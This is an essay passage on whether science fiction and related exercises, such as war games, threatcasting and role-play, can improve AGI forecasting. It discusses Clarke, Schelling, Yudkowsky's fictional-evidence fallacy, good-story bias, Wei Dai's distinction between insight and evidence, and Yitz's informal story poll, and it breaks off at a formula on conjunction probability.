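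The table extends the example to a much smaller starting probability and to three independent results of the same strength. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Starting probability | After one result | After three results |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

The middle row helps the case for fiction most. A story doesn't have to persuade anyone that its future is likely. If it moves a reader from zero to one in ten thousand, later evidence can do the rest, so a story can be useful even if it is worthless as evidence. (Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI, draws a similar line between insight and evidence.)

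However, the probabilities of competing futures can't add up to more than 100%. Giving fifty strange stories 2% each would leave nothing for ordinary futures, so a forecaster who has read many such stories has to give most of them a tiny probability.

The zero is also a little artificial. People who have never thought of something haven't ruled it out, and surprising evidence can still lead them to it. In 1895, Wilhelm Röntgen noticed a screen glowing when it shouldn't have been, and worked out the explanation afterwards, with no prior hypothesis about X-rays. So imagination mostly saves time, because someone who already has the hypothesis will recognise the evidence sooner. A few months might matter a great deal with AGI, but this is a more modest benefit than the bottom row of the table suggests.

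A cautious forecaster can also reserve some probability for "something I haven't thought of". This protects her from overconfidence but gives her little to look for, because a hypothesis with no content doesn't make any one result more likely than another.

### Clarke's two failures

Arthur C. Clarke's *Profiles of the Future* (1962), which the blog post *Quotes* (2025) excerpts at length, gives the classic account of how experts fail to foresee the future. Clarke sorted their mistakes into failures of nerve and failures of imagination. He wrote that his only concern was "with what, not with when".

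In a failure of nerve, the expert has all the relevant facts but can't accept where they lead. In 1926 Professor A. W. Bickerton calculated that each gram of a projectile needs 15,180 calories to escape the Earth's gravity. Nitroglycerine supplies fewer than 1,500 calories per gram, so he concluded that shooting at the Moon was basically impossible. Clarke replied that only the payload has to escape, not the fuel, so the figures just meant burning at least ten pounds of explosive for each pound sent up. Rocket pioneers had also pointed out years earlier that kerosene and liquid oxygen hold more energy than nitroglycerine. A Soviet probe hit the Moon 33 years after Bickerton's calculation.

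Clarke (1962), in *Hazards of Prophecy*, illustrates the other kind of mistake with the philosopher Auguste Comte, who declared in 1835 that we could never learn what the stars are made of. Comte had his facts right but didn't allow for undiscovered ones, and astronomers soon proved him wrong with the spectroscope. Ernest Rutherford, who did more than anyone to reveal the structure of the atom, made fun of people who expected to harness its energy, but physicists started the first chain reaction five years after he died. Clarke concluded that too much knowledge "can clog the wheels of imagination".

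Clarke picked these cases because the experts were wrong. He leaves out the cases where experts called something impossible and were right, as with perpetual motion. This is hindsight selection again, this time of experts' failures rather than novelists' successes.

His own examples also make it doubtful that imagination could have helped. He says nobody could have imagined the spectroscope, that even "the most daring prophet" never suggested X-rays, and that such breakthroughs "can never be anticipated". If so, reading novels would not have helped Comte, who could at best have reserved some probability for the unknown.

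About eight years later, in an article for a magazine at the California Institute of Technology, Clarke used the phrase "failure of imagination" for a mistake that novelists are better placed to correct. The chief engineer of the British Post Office had supposedly said that Americans might need the telephone, but that Britain had plenty of messenger boys. No undiscovered fact misled him. He understood the device, but he saw it only as a substitute for the boys and couldn't picture what it would do to business and social life. Avoiding that mistake takes a good sense of how people live, and writers such as Murray Leinster, who foresaw the trouble over dangerous requests to a computer, had it. (In the same article Clarke expected "ultra-intelligent machines", probably by 2001.)

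Simon Newcomb's forecast about flight shows that imagination doesn't always prevent forecasting errors. Newcomb, a leading American astronomer, published what he believed was a demonstration that no practical machine could carry people on long flights. At about the same time, the Wright brothers were fitting a petrol engine to a pair of wings. Newcomb had imagined flight himself, in a science fiction novel about an antigravity machine, but he chose the wrong mechanism and failed to see that the right one was already available. Clarke classes this as a failure of nerve.

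The recent underestimates of AI look much more like failures of nerve than of imagination. Everybody who answered the surveys of the early 2020s had heard of machines that reason and write, and the researchers among them knew that larger networks kept getting better, yet they still predicted too little progress. Reading more fiction about intelligent machines might have made that trend easier to believe, but it would not have given them a hypothesis they lacked.

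Clarke thought almost all reliable prophets would turn out to read or write science fiction, but that no more than one per cent of its readers would be reliable prophets. If he was right, a taste for the genre is almost no help in deciding whom to trust. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, turns Clarke's view into a dilemma on his website, The Technium, where he says that any believable prediction will be wrong and any correct one unbelievable. That may be a reason not to dismiss a forecast because it sounds absurd, but it doesn't help anyone choose among the thousands of absurd forecasts.

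### Other people's blind spots

The economist Thomas Schelling made the best-known remark about unconsidered possibilities in a 1987 essay on war games, quoted in Conversable Economist (2020). He wrote that a person, however rigorous his analysis or heroic his imagination, cannot draw up "a list of the things that would never occur to him". He jokingly called this an impossibility theorem.

Schelling was explaining why imagination isn't enough, though people now quote the line in praise of it. He grants that games are good at motivating people and letting them try out policies they wouldn't dare to propose, but a solitary analyst could in principle reach the same insights in other ways. The analyst can't surprise himself, however, and needs an opponent who makes a move he hadn't considered.

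A novelist can be that other person, and the less she has in common with AI forecasters, the better. This is a reason to value writers without technical insight, though their ignorance is otherwise a handicap. It also suggests that familiar science fiction has less to offer than it seems, because many AI researchers grew up on Asimov and Clarke and already know their ideas. Schelling's opponent also reacts to your plan, which a finished book or a dead novelist can't do.

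A story can also show readers an assumption they didn't know they were making. The critic Darko Suvin called this effect "cognitive estrangement" in 1979. The writer changes something about the world and works out the consequences logically, and the reader's own world starts to look like one arrangement among several. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) uses the idea to explain how fiction can contribute to research. Suvin was describing the genre's effect on its readers, not claiming that it predicts anything.

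"Lena" (2021), a short story by the writer who publishes as qntm, is written as an encyclopedia entry about the first scan of a human brain that can run on a computer. Companies copy the scan and put the copies to work, and the entry drily explains how to keep them cooperative. Researchers usually ask survey respondents when machines will outperform human workers, which makes it natural to picture one machine replacing one person. Someone who has read "Lena" is likely to wonder how many copies there will be. The economic effect of AGI depends heavily on that number, and a forecaster can research it with ordinary data on chips and electricity, even though the brain scan in the story may never exist.

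### What the RAND review recommends

Sarma and colleagues recommend using fiction alongside numerical forecasts, partly because it may give decision-makers a feel for possibilities that the numerical models handle badly.

This suggestion is sensible and requires only that fiction can prompt ideas. The review's stronger claim, that fiction has already predicted breaks from a trend, is unsourced, and its three examples (cyberspace, social media and the attention economy) are weaker than they appear.

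William Gibson coined the word "cyberspace" in a 1982 story and made it famous in *Neuromancer*. By then the American military's ARPANET had been linking computers for more than a decade and carrying email for most of that time. A trend line would have been enough to predict that more people would use computer networks. Gibson added a shared hallucination that hackers enter through electrodes, where a company's data looks like a city at night. That broke from the trend, and it hasn't happened. The word stuck because people used it for the network they got instead. Gibson also missed mobile phones, and in one scene his AI gets the hero's attention by ringing a row of payphones as he walks past.

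Orson Scott Card's *Ender's Game* (1985) is a better example for social media. In the novel, two clever children become politically powerful by posting opinions online under false names. Online discussion groups had existed since about 1980, so Card didn't foresee the technology, but he did foresee one of its consequences, which is that readers often wouldn't know who was talking.

The attention economy already existed in the 1830s, when newspapers were selling their readers' attention to advertisers. Frederik Pohl and C. M. Kornbluth exaggerated this business into a world run by advertising agencies in *The Space Merchants* (1953). Herbert Simon explained the economics in nonfiction in 1971, observing that plentiful information makes attention scarce.

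In each case, the successful part of the prediction extended something that already existed, so the examples don't support the review's claim that fiction is good at foreseeing discontinuous change. Writers also described breaks that never came, which could have misled a government that used their stories to prepare. American science fiction magazines of the 1950s, for example, were full of telepathy, partly because John W. Campbell, the most influential editor of the period, believed in it.

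Fiction can be shown to have predictive value only if the breaks in trends it described happened more often than those it didn't. Clarke thought stories had already covered nearly all possible events. If he was right, there are almost no undescribed events to compare against, and we can learn very little about whether an event will happen from its appearance in a story.

The review's practical recommendations include no role for fiction. Its list of people who could expose blind spots in AI forecasting includes econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and researchers on complex systems, but not novelists.

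### A lawyer's thirty candidates

Subhomoy Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, gives fiction a clearer role. Bakshi wants to know what any general intelligence would need, whether or not it resembles a language model. The paper starts with 30 candidate requirements, such as symbols that refer to things in the world or the ability to reason about causes. Bakshi examines them from the standpoint of AI research, anthropology, law and economics. Bakshi keeps a candidate if general intelligence requires it, it doesn't follow from another requirement, it belongs to a level of description that no other entry covers, and at least two independent fields support it. Merging overlapping candidates leaves 23.

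Fiction may suggest hypotheses but can't support them. Bakshi takes this rule from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between discovering a hypothesis and justifying it, and sums it up as "fiction proposes, the four lenses dispose". The objection that stories prove nothing doesn't apply under this rule, because they aren't used as evidence.

It is less clear that many of the ideas came from fiction. Bakshi discusses six requirements in detail and cites at least one novel or comic as anticipating each, but some of these works appeared after the relevant scholarship. China Miéville's *Embassytown*, about aliens whose language can only refer to real things, was published in 2011, but Stevan Harnad had described the problem of connecting symbols to the world in 1990. Judea Pearl had formalised causal reasoning more than a decade before Andy Weir's *The Martian* illustrated it. Other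 works did come first, such as Asimov's *Foundation* stories, about institutions that steer a civilisation for centuries, which are decades older than the economics Bakshi compares them with. But Bakshi also says that watching lawyers reason directly suggested several of the requirements, and the paper doesn't show that researchers would have missed any of them without the novels.

The filter also makes such a case hard to find. A requirement needs support from two established fields, so an idea that only a novelist has had will probably fail. That standard is reasonable for a list of well-supported requirements, but it tends to remove the unfamiliar hypotheses that make fiction attractive.

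Bakshi uses the finished list to argue that scaling up current systems cannot produce AGI by itself, citing, among other evidence, scores on earlier versions of the ARC-AGI puzzles. In late 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored about 87.5% on the original version, but in 2025 the best competition entry scored only about 24% on a new, harder version. Sarma and colleagues report that by February 2026 a Google model had scored roughly 85% on that version. Bakshi expected AI systems to beat such tests one after another, and doesn't think that beating them shows general intelligence. Still, each rapid rise in scores makes it harder to use the earlier low scores as a sign that scaling has reached its limit.

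### Putting writers to work

Some organisations commission their own speculative fiction. Intel, the chipmaker, did so because its engineers had to design chips years before anyone would use them. Brian David Johnson, then the company's futurist, described the method in *Science Fiction Prototyping* (2011). The writer picks a piece of real research, builds a world around it, and introduces the moment when the technology changes that world. The writer then works out how this affects the characters and how they adapt or fail to. Finally, the writer and the engineers discuss what they have learned and what they might build differently. Intel also hired established novelists, including Scarlett Thomas, to write stories based on its laboratories' work.

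The French defence ministry announced in 2019 that it would recruit science fiction writers, and its Red Team began presenting scenarios the following year. About ten writers, artists and other specialists imagined threats to France between 2030 and 2060. Academics advised them on whether the science was plausible, and military staff considered how the armed forces might respond. The ministry published some of the scenarios and kept others secret. One early scenario describes stateless people who form a pirate nation at sea. In another, people live inside filtered versions of reality, which makes it hard for the army to warn them of an attack because they don't all see the same city.

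Johnson later developed threatcasting with the Army Cyber Institute at West Point and Arizona State University. Experts first brief the participants on technology, economics and culture. Small groups then invent a person in a particular place about ten years ahead, and describe how a threat such as an AI-assisted cyberattack affects that person. They work backwards, listing actions that could prevent the attack and "flags", events outside the defenders' control that would show that this future is approaching. Finally, analysts look for patterns across the groups' stories.

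Threatcasting is the easiest of these methods to connect with forecasting because of its flags. A good flag, like the evidence in the Bayesian example, is an event that is much more likely if the imagined future is approaching. People can also check whether it happened. If the groups attached a date and a probability to each flag, they would have a forecasting record within a few years.

Role-play exercises about AI come closest to what Schelling wanted, since the players can surprise one another. In Intelligence Rising, a game that Shahar Avin of Cambridge and colleagues developed, teams play governments and AI companies. Each turn covers a few years, during which the teams choose what research to fund and which policies to adopt, negotiate, and sometimes keep secrets. Facilitators decide what happens, partly by rolling dice. In a 2024 paper, Ross Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew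 on the facilitators' experience of 43 games and reported that races between the teams were often destabilising. However, the designers had written the rules of the race, so this finding partly reflects what they already believed.

RAND ran a series of exercises in 2024 about the arrival of AGI. Sarma and colleagues report that the players' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. This is useful to know before a policy meeting, but it doesn't show which definition or warning time is realistic.

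### Has anyone checked?

None of the programmes at Intel, the French ministry or West Point appears to have published a comparison of forecasts made with and without its stories, so they provide no evidence that the method makes anyone a better forecaster. Their organisers could fairly reply that they were trying to improve designs and plans, and that a scenario succeeds if it leads a government to prevent the attack it describes. Psychologists have tested scenario training in experiments, though without professional novelists.

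War games have a longer history, and their results depend heavily on the players. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes how two divisions of RAND built political-military games in the 1950s to study nuclear war. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. Someone who watched only one division play would have formed a confident and possibly mistaken idea of how a crisis unfolds.

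*Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) recounts a 1964 exchange in which Robert Levine, Schelling and William Jones argued about crisis games in drafts sent through RAND's internal mail. Levine worried that readers would treat the outcome of a game as a confirmed finding. Schelling defended games as a source of ideas, which they can be even if their outcomes are unrealistic.

Some war games had realistic outcomes. According to War on the Rocks, a 1962 American game about Vietnam foreshadowed a long war of attrition, two years before the Gulf of Tonkin incident drew the United States in further. Later games with different players and designs had much the same result, so luck is a less likely explanation. But historians remember these games because the war followed, and nobody has counted the games about wars that never happened.

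Brown and Paxson (1975), in *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games*, made a more systematic check. In 1962, two-sided teams at RAND played a planning game six times, building up American and Soviet forces over ten imaginary years. Brown and Paxson compared the results with the forces the two countries later built. The main reasons for the differences included changes of policy and new technologies that the players hadn't foreseen. Imagination is supposed to anticipate such surprises, but the game wasn't a fair test of it, because the organisers left out role-playing and wanted to familiarise people with the planning problem, not to forecast.

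The best evidence that acting out a situation can improve forecasts comes from Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher. In the early 2000s he gave people disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, including an employment dispute and a hostile takeover bid, and asked them to pick from a short list the decision the parties had reached. Students who only read the descriptions were right about 30% of the time, little better than chance, and experts in game theory did about as well. When students played the parties and argued out the conflicts, their decisions matched the real ones about 60% of the time.

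Green's participants knew who the parties were and what they were fighting about, and they had a prewritten list of possible outcomes. A role-play about AGI has none of these advantages. His result gives some reason to trust role-plays to predict how a government and an AI company might bargain once both know what the system can do, but very little reason to trust them to predict what kind of system it will be.

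## Can a story count as evidence about the future?

Nobody knew the outcome of Kesten Green's role-plays until the players had finished arguing. A novelist decides how her story ends, so the ending can't confirm a belief about the world as an experiment can. Even so, people cite films and novels as evidence when they argue about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, found that more than half the time, people first responded to the subject by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He named this mistake in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, and explained it in an essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007).

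### Arguing from a film

Yudkowsky accepts that people who mention *The Terminator* don't believe it is true. He asks what is wrong with using it as a starting point anyway, when its writers have already given the future some thought.

His answer begins with the writer's job. Even the most careful science fiction writer has to tell a story, and a good story needs things that a forecast doesn't. A reader who knew how stories distort the future could try to correct for it, but Yudkowsky thinks this would not be enough. A forecaster can spread her probability over many outcomes, while a storyteller has to pick one. He shows this with a parody in which Bob Merkelthud creeps into an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. Characters can be ignorant, but their author can't say "I don't know". (One reader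 of the essay found an exception in Mark Twain, who ended "A Medieval Romance" by admitting that he couldn't see how to get his heroine out of trouble.)

Another reader had tried writing a story by the rules of a role-playing game, which leave some events to dice. Yudkowsky replied that using chance doesn't help if the story still has only one outcome. An analyst can forecast the stock market by giving it a 60% chance of rising, but not by rolling a die and announcing that it will fall.

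A large number of stories might be better evidence. Programs that play Go have judged positions by finishing the game at random many times and counting the wins. A third reader wondered whether people could sample the future in the same way. The method works only if the samples resemble what could really happen. Writers choose plots that readers will enjoy, so the number of novels about robot revolts mostly reflects how well such novels sell.

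Yudkowsky also thinks people remember a film as if its events had happened somewhere else. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on August 29, 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. But when he says "Suppose we build a very smart AI", people bring up the nuclear war this led to in *The Terminator*, as if it had happened on Alpha Centauri. They also expect anyone with a computer connected to their brain to be as cold as the Borg, the half-mechanical villains of *Star Trek*.

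Yudkowsky once caught himself treating fiction as evidence. In a discussion of whether brain implants would make people much smarter, someone pointed out that Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

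Starting from a film also limits which possibilities people discuss. Journalists used to ask Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, which he compares to asking whether the government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich. Both questions leave out every other option. A conversation that starts with *The Terminator* soon turns to robot armies and who would win. It may never reach the questions he considers more important, such as how many different kinds of mind an AI could have.

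He thinks the worst effect is that other people's imaginations replace one's own. He quotes Robert Pirsig's account of a student who couldn't write about her town because she couldn't recall hearing anything about it worth repeating, and it hadn't occurred to her to go and look for herself.

But people who avoid science fiction don't necessarily think for themselves. One comment under the essay argues that they often picture the future as the present with silver jumpsuits and jetpacks, because they haven't read a hundred different versions of it. If that is right, the best way to counter the influence of one film may be to read many novels. Yudkowsky hardly objects to fiction as such, since he later wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long novel meant to teach clear thinking.

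### A hundred bits

The most original part of the essay is about how forecasters find a hypothesis, which they have to do before weighing it. When a question has a huge number of possible answers, finding the right one is usually harder than checking it. Someone who begins by asking whether AI will put us into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has skipped the search for the right answer.

Yudkowsky measures the search in bits. An observation that is twice as likely if a hypothesis is true as if it is false provides one bit of evidence for the hypothesis and doubles its odds. In general, *n* bits multiply the odds by 2ⁿ, so ten bits multiply them by 1,024. An experimental result that is ten times as likely under one hypothesis as under its rival provides about 3.3 bits. The game of twenty questions is similar. Each answer can halve the number of possibilities, and twenty halvings can pick out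 one object from about a million.

He calls the capsules of *The Matrix* a "100-bit proposition", meaning that the odds against it are about 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 before any evidence raises its probability.

| Bits of evidence | Odds for the proposition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2¹⁰⁰ | about 1 in 10³⁰ |
| 50 | 1 to 2⁵⁰ | about 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| 90 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 98 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
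| 105 | 32 to 1 | 97% |

It takes 98 bits of evidence to make the proposition worth discussing, and only seven more to make it nearly certain. People who ask "*The Matrix*, yes or no?" treat it as if somebody had already collected the first 98 bits, but the film's writers invented the capsules to make the film exciting.

The figure of 100 bits is only an illustration, and it depends on how much of the film the question includes. If each detail had a one-in-eight chance of being true, given the earlier ones, it would add three bits to the evidence needed, and about 33 details would bring the total to 100. Most people who mention *The Matrix* probably have only one or two details in mind, such as that machines might end up controlling us. That claim is far less specific, so it needs far less evidence before it is worth considering.

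One of Yudkowsky's readers defends such references as "a method of lossy compression", like a small image file that leaves out some detail. Asking whether someone has seen *The Matrix* takes a few seconds, while explaining how a person could live in a simulated world takes much longer. The reader admits the method adds noise, since the listener may keep the wrong details. This is a good defence of using films as shorthand, but it doesn't make them evidence.

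It also matters where the writer found the idea. When a novelist takes a mechanism from published research, as Richard Powers did, scientists have already done much of the searching, but then the reader's evidence is the research, not the novel.

### What a good story needs

Yudkowsky took his main example of how stories distort our view of the future from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom asks when his readers last saw a film in which humanity suddenly went extinct, without warning and without another civilisation taking its place. Such an extinction may be much more probable than heroes defeating an invasion of robot warriors, but it "wouldn't be much fun to watch". If films and novels shape our sense of what is realistic, we will tend to overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories. Bostrom calls this good-story bias, and suggests giving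 more probability to boring hypotheses and less to dramatic ones.

Bostrom's argument depends on that "if". He only supposes that fiction shapes our sense of what is realistic, and he describes the data on how people misjudge risks as ambiguous. Psychologists have since tested the effects of vivid detail more directly. He also doesn't say how large the correction should be. Computers that hold conversations and solve famous mathematical problems were standard in science fiction, and a forecaster who had lowered their probability for that reason in 2015 would have made her forecasts worse.

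Gary Westfahl, a scholar of science fiction, counts the genre's love of drama among the reasons its predictions fail. His chapter in Westfahl and Palumbo's *Science Fiction and the Prediction of the Future* describes seven fallacies behind these failures. Several are ordinary forecasting mistakes, such as assuming that a trend will continue forever or that everyone will be able to afford a new invention. The one that comes from storytelling is the "Fallacy of Drama", the assumption that a single event or person will bring about a major change. As a counterexample, Westfahl points out that Americans came to accept unmarried couples living together between the 1950s and the 1970s without any heroine leading a campaign.

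He concludes that catastrophes are unlikely and that people will mostly go on living as they do now. Bostrom thinks that correcting for good-story bias might make extinction look more likely, because films rarely show the duller ways humanity could die out. The two conclusions are compatible, since a future can make a dull story either because little happens or because everyone dies at once. A forecaster who knows about the bias has a reason to doubt predictions of a robot war, but she still has to judge which of the dull futures is more likely.

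The economist Robin Hanson published a more detailed list of science fiction's biases in December 2006. LessWrong's *Overcoming Bias* sums up his post as "Conflicts between good story telling and good forecasting". Hanson was quoting John Cramer, a physicist and novelist, who had written the list for Foresight Institute's *Foresight Update No. 8* (1990), a newsletter about nanotechnology. Cramer describes these conflicts:

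- A story needs suspense, and a technology that is too powerful spoils it.
- Readers need to recognise the world, so most stories extend present or past trends and make few radical changes.
- A writer has to concentrate on a few characters, but thousands of people take part in a real technological revolution.
- Characters can't be much more intelligent than their author, although the real future may contain minds that are.

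Stories about AI show all of these. In *Galatea 2.2*, a neuroscientist and a novelist train the network largely between them, but more people worked on GPT-6 Astra than a novelist would want to introduce. Roald Dahl's machine ruins authors, but England otherwise stays much as it was in 1953. In *Marooned in Realtime*, Vinge avoids describing superhuman minds by putting his characters into suspended animation until the rest of humanity has vanished.

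These biases distort stories in different directions. A writer who wants suspense and a familiar setting tends to understate how much a powerful technology would change the world, while one who wants drama tends to overstate wars and revolts. A reader therefore can't correct for these biases by expecting less of everything a story depicts.

Cramer argues that science fiction predicts badly. He says he knows of no story that accurately predicted AIDS, the opening of the Iron Curtain, junk bonds or Dan Quayle, then the US vice-president. He also lists a supernova that appeared in 1987, which astronomers hadn't predicted either. Most of these failures show only that the future is hard to predict.

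In *The Economics of Science Fiction*, Hanson criticises hard science fiction writers, who try to remain realistic, and people who make similar projections outside fiction. He finds that they often combine reasonable physics or computing with "laughable economic assumptions", because few of them know much social science. A novelist's understanding of people is therefore not enough reason to trust their predictions about the consequences of a machine, since they may know how a jealous neighbour behaves without knowing what happens when wages collapse.

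Simon Kuznets, the economist who did much to develop the measurement of national income, said that science fiction writers had forecast more accurately than economists, as the economic historian Robert Fogel recalls in a passage quoted by Econlib (2006). Economists in 1850, and again at the end of the century, had thought that progress had been too fast to continue. Kuznets doesn't seem to have counted the writers' failures, and there was very little science fiction to read in 1850. Like the most optimistic AI forecasters, the writers may also have done well simply because progress stayed fast.

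### Insight without evidence

Wei Dai replied to Yudkowsky in 2010 that fiction can provide insight even if it can't provide much evidence. His example was Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), in which researchers exploring an ancient archive wake a hostile superintelligence. Dai wrote that the insights he gained from the novel had greatly influenced his life.

People learn something new about the world from evidence, while insight helps them see what follows from what they already know. A perfect reasoner would not need insight, because she would see every consequence of her knowledge at once. Real people can't do this. For example, every chess player knows the rules, which determine whether White can force a win, but nobody knows whether White can. Alex Flint gives a similar example in *When does an insight count as evidence?*, one of the essays Dai was responding to. Flint asks for the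 probability that P = NP, an unsolved problem in computer science, and remarks that the axioms of set theory already contain all the relevant information.

A story can therefore teach its readers something without giving them new data. Someone who meets I. J. Good's argument about self-improving machines in a story can examine the reasoning for herself, and the argument is no weaker for appearing in fiction. But she can't work out whether a large enough telephone network would wake up by thinking about Clarke's story, because the answer depends on facts about networks that she doesn't have. Fiction is thus more useful for finding arguments than for choosing between mechanisms.

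In his reply, Dai accepts Yudkowsky's central claim. He agrees that an event doesn't become more likely because it happens in a story, and that people shouldn't let *The Matrix* and *The Terminator* dominate their thinking. He mainly disagrees about whether it is worth drawing on other people's imaginations. Yudkowsky's own arithmetic partly supports Dai, because if most of the work is in finding a hypothesis worth considering, a story that provides one saves its readers a lot of effort.

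Stories are hard to use as evidence because writers think up far more hypotheses than they have reason to believe. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the galaxy is divided into zones, and advanced intelligence is impossible in those nearer the centre. This lets Vinge write about people in a universe that also contains superintelligences, but it isn't evidence about the real galaxy. Readers have to separate the insight from the plot device, and Dai asks whether people can learn to do this. One person who answered him had found *Nineteen Eighty-Four* amazingly useful at first, but later decided that it had caused too much paranoia.

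Considering a hypothesis also takes time. *Against strong bayesianism* points out that ideal reasoners consider every hypothesis only because they have infinite computing power. In the paper's dialogue, one speaker has randomly thought that the universe might contain exactly a googolplex of atoms, and wonders whether a higher power planted the thought as a clue. The other replies that this type of evidence isn't worth tracking. A forecaster can treat an idea the same way if its only support is that a novelist once had it.

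### What an author's choice is worth

Another reply to Yudkowsky is that a careful author's choices show what a thoughtful person expects. Yudkowsky grants this in his discussion of Tunç Blumenthal. He says he could have argued that Vinge, perhaps for reasons unrelated to his own best forecast, chose to depict Tunç as crippled, and then given that choice "an appropriate weight of evidence".

The appropriate weight is probably small. Suppose an author has a two-thirds chance of expecting some event if it is really coming, and a one-third chance if it isn't. If she says in an essay that she expects it, this supplies one bit of evidence, and a reader who had given the event a 20% chance should raise this to 33%. In a novel she also has to think about the plot. Suppose she includes the event 60% of the time if she expects it and 40% of the time if she doesn't. The chance that it appears in her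 novel is then

(⅔ × 0.6) + (⅓ × 0.4) = 53% if the event is coming, and

(⅓ × 0.6) + (⅔ × 0.4) = 47% if it isn't.

The likelihood ratio is 8 to 7, or about a fifth of a bit, so a reader who starts at 20% should move only to 22%. These numbers are invented, but the novel is weaker evidence than the essay as long as plot affects what the author writes.

A novel adds even less when its author has also made the argument in an essay. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That forecast is a better guide to what he expected than the amount of hardware he left to Tunç, because it has a date and can turn out wrong.

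A story can also mislead readers about its author's beliefs. Karel Čapek rejected the idea of machines replacing people, yet the robots win in his play *R.U.R.* A reader who took their victory as evidence of what Čapek expected in 1920 would have raised their estimate of its probability, whereas Čapek would have lowered it. Westfahl and Palumbo quote Harlan Ellison, who called writers "merely paid liars" when a newspaper asked him to predict the future.

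Stories may give better evidence about their readers than about future events. *Learning from counterfactuals*, a 2020 post on LessWrong, argues that although the events in a story are invented, a reader's emotional reaction to them is real and can teach her something about herself. Such reactions could inform some forecasts about AI. If many readers of *Klara and the Sun* grow fond of its artificial girl, that is a small reason to expect people to grow fond of real machines like her.

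A commenter on that post warns that readers easily absorb a story's assumptions about cause and effect along with its emotions. If a novelist wrongly believes that a certain policy makes people happy, she can write a convincing novel in which it does. Readers who enjoy the happy ending may then support the policy, though they have learned only that they like seeing people happy.

### The future as the best story

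Yitz, the artist whose predictions for 2025 were more accurate about people than about machines, suggested in a speculative post from July 2022 that asking which future would make the best story can help predict what will happen. LessWrong lists the post under Yudkowsky's fallacy. LessWrong's *Good-Story Bias* says that people make predictions sound like good stories "when nature optimizes for no such thing", but Yitz wonders whether nature might favor good stories after all.

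Part of the argument is that storytelling is a way of modelling the world, especially how people behave, so a satisfying plot may reflect reality better than we would naively think. A stranger part is that we may be living in a simulation. If so, its makers may have designed it to be entertaining, since most detailed social simulations today are for video games and chatbots. As a teenager, Yitz half believed this and on that basis predicted Donald Trump's election months before anyone else in their social circle. Yitz calls this weak evidence.

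To see how a story about AI would go, Yitz gave a plot to three groups on the chat service Discord that knew little about the rationalist movement, the community around LessWrong. Yitz asked them to imagine they were halfway through a novel about the "Thinkers", who believe they have found a way to make much better predictions. The Thinkers predict that people will build a hyper-intelligent machine without human morality and that it will destroy humanity. Their leaders want to prevent this by first building a machine that shares human goals, but don't yet know how to give it those goals. Yitz then asked the groups what would happen next and how the book would end.

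The most common answer was that the Thinkers would cause the disaster they feared by building an AI and overlooking something crucial. One member of a group about editing Wikipedia called this the cliché ending, and suggested a variation in which the Thinkers tell their AI to stop anyone from creating an evil AI, and it wipes out humanity to make sure. A member of a group about an independent video game preferred an ending in which the machine learns to see the good in people and falls in love with one of the Thinkers.

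The poll was informal, and Yitz quotes only eight respondents. It also didn't test the proposal, because Yitz asked how they would expect the plot of a book to go, and specifically not what would happen in real life. Their answers therefore reflect their familiarity with the genre. Anyone who knows *Frankenstein* can guess how a story about overconfident inventors will go, particularly when they're told that the inventors don't know how to finish their invention. Yitz had also already written into the plot that the worried people build the machine themselves, so the respondents didn't predict that.

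Justis, who proofread the post, raised a similar objection, which Yitz printed in a footnote. Stock plots survive because they reliably produce certain feelings, whether or not they are realistic. Couples in romance novels, for example, often start out disliking each other, whereas most real couples like each other from the beginning. Justis thought the poll might still show how people would feel about the Thinkers. If readers see a group as the doomed villains of a story, they probably won't support it. That could matter to a real organisation trying to win public trust, but it doesn't make the disaster more likely.

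The Trump prediction is also weak evidence for Yitz's method. If Hillary Clinton had won, the election of the first woman president would have made a good story too, and someone using the method could have claimed success. History may look like a good plot partly because historians write more about revolutions than about quiet decades.

Westfahl and Palumbo describe a small test in which dull predictions easily beat entertaining ones. Every year, *Los Angeles Times* columnist Jack Smith collected the tabloids' predictions for the coming year and predicted the opposite. He said that Princess Diana would not enter a nunnery and that Frank Sinatra would not run for president, and he was always right. His record shows why a forecaster should start with how often such events happen rather than how entertaining they would be to read about. It doesn't show that interesting events never happen, because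 almost any prediction as specific as the tabloids' will fail.

A commenter on Yitz's post pointed out that many stories began as cautionary tales. If such a tale works, people avoid the disaster and the story is wrong as a forecast. The respondents' favourite ending could therefore be unreliable because people have heard it so often and taken it seriously, but only if the warning changed what the builders did.

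Another commenter proposed a better test, in which Yitz would describe historical groups with comparable ambitions, such as the founders of the United States or the Nazis, disguise the details, and ask respondents how each story would end. Comparing the answers with what happened would show whether a sense of plot helps people predict anything. Yitz liked the idea, and guessed that the method would do worse in most areas but might help in a few.

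## What does imagining a future do to people's judgement?

People who imagine an event, or explain how it could happen, usually then judge it more likely. Psychologists have found this with elections, illnesses and international crises, mostly in experiments on students. Reading or writing a detailed story about AGI is a similar exercise, so it may change someone's forecast even if she knows the story is invented. Few researchers have compared such forecasts with what happened, so there is little evidence on whether the change makes them more accurate.

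### Detail and probability

Adding a detail to a prediction can't make it more probable. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

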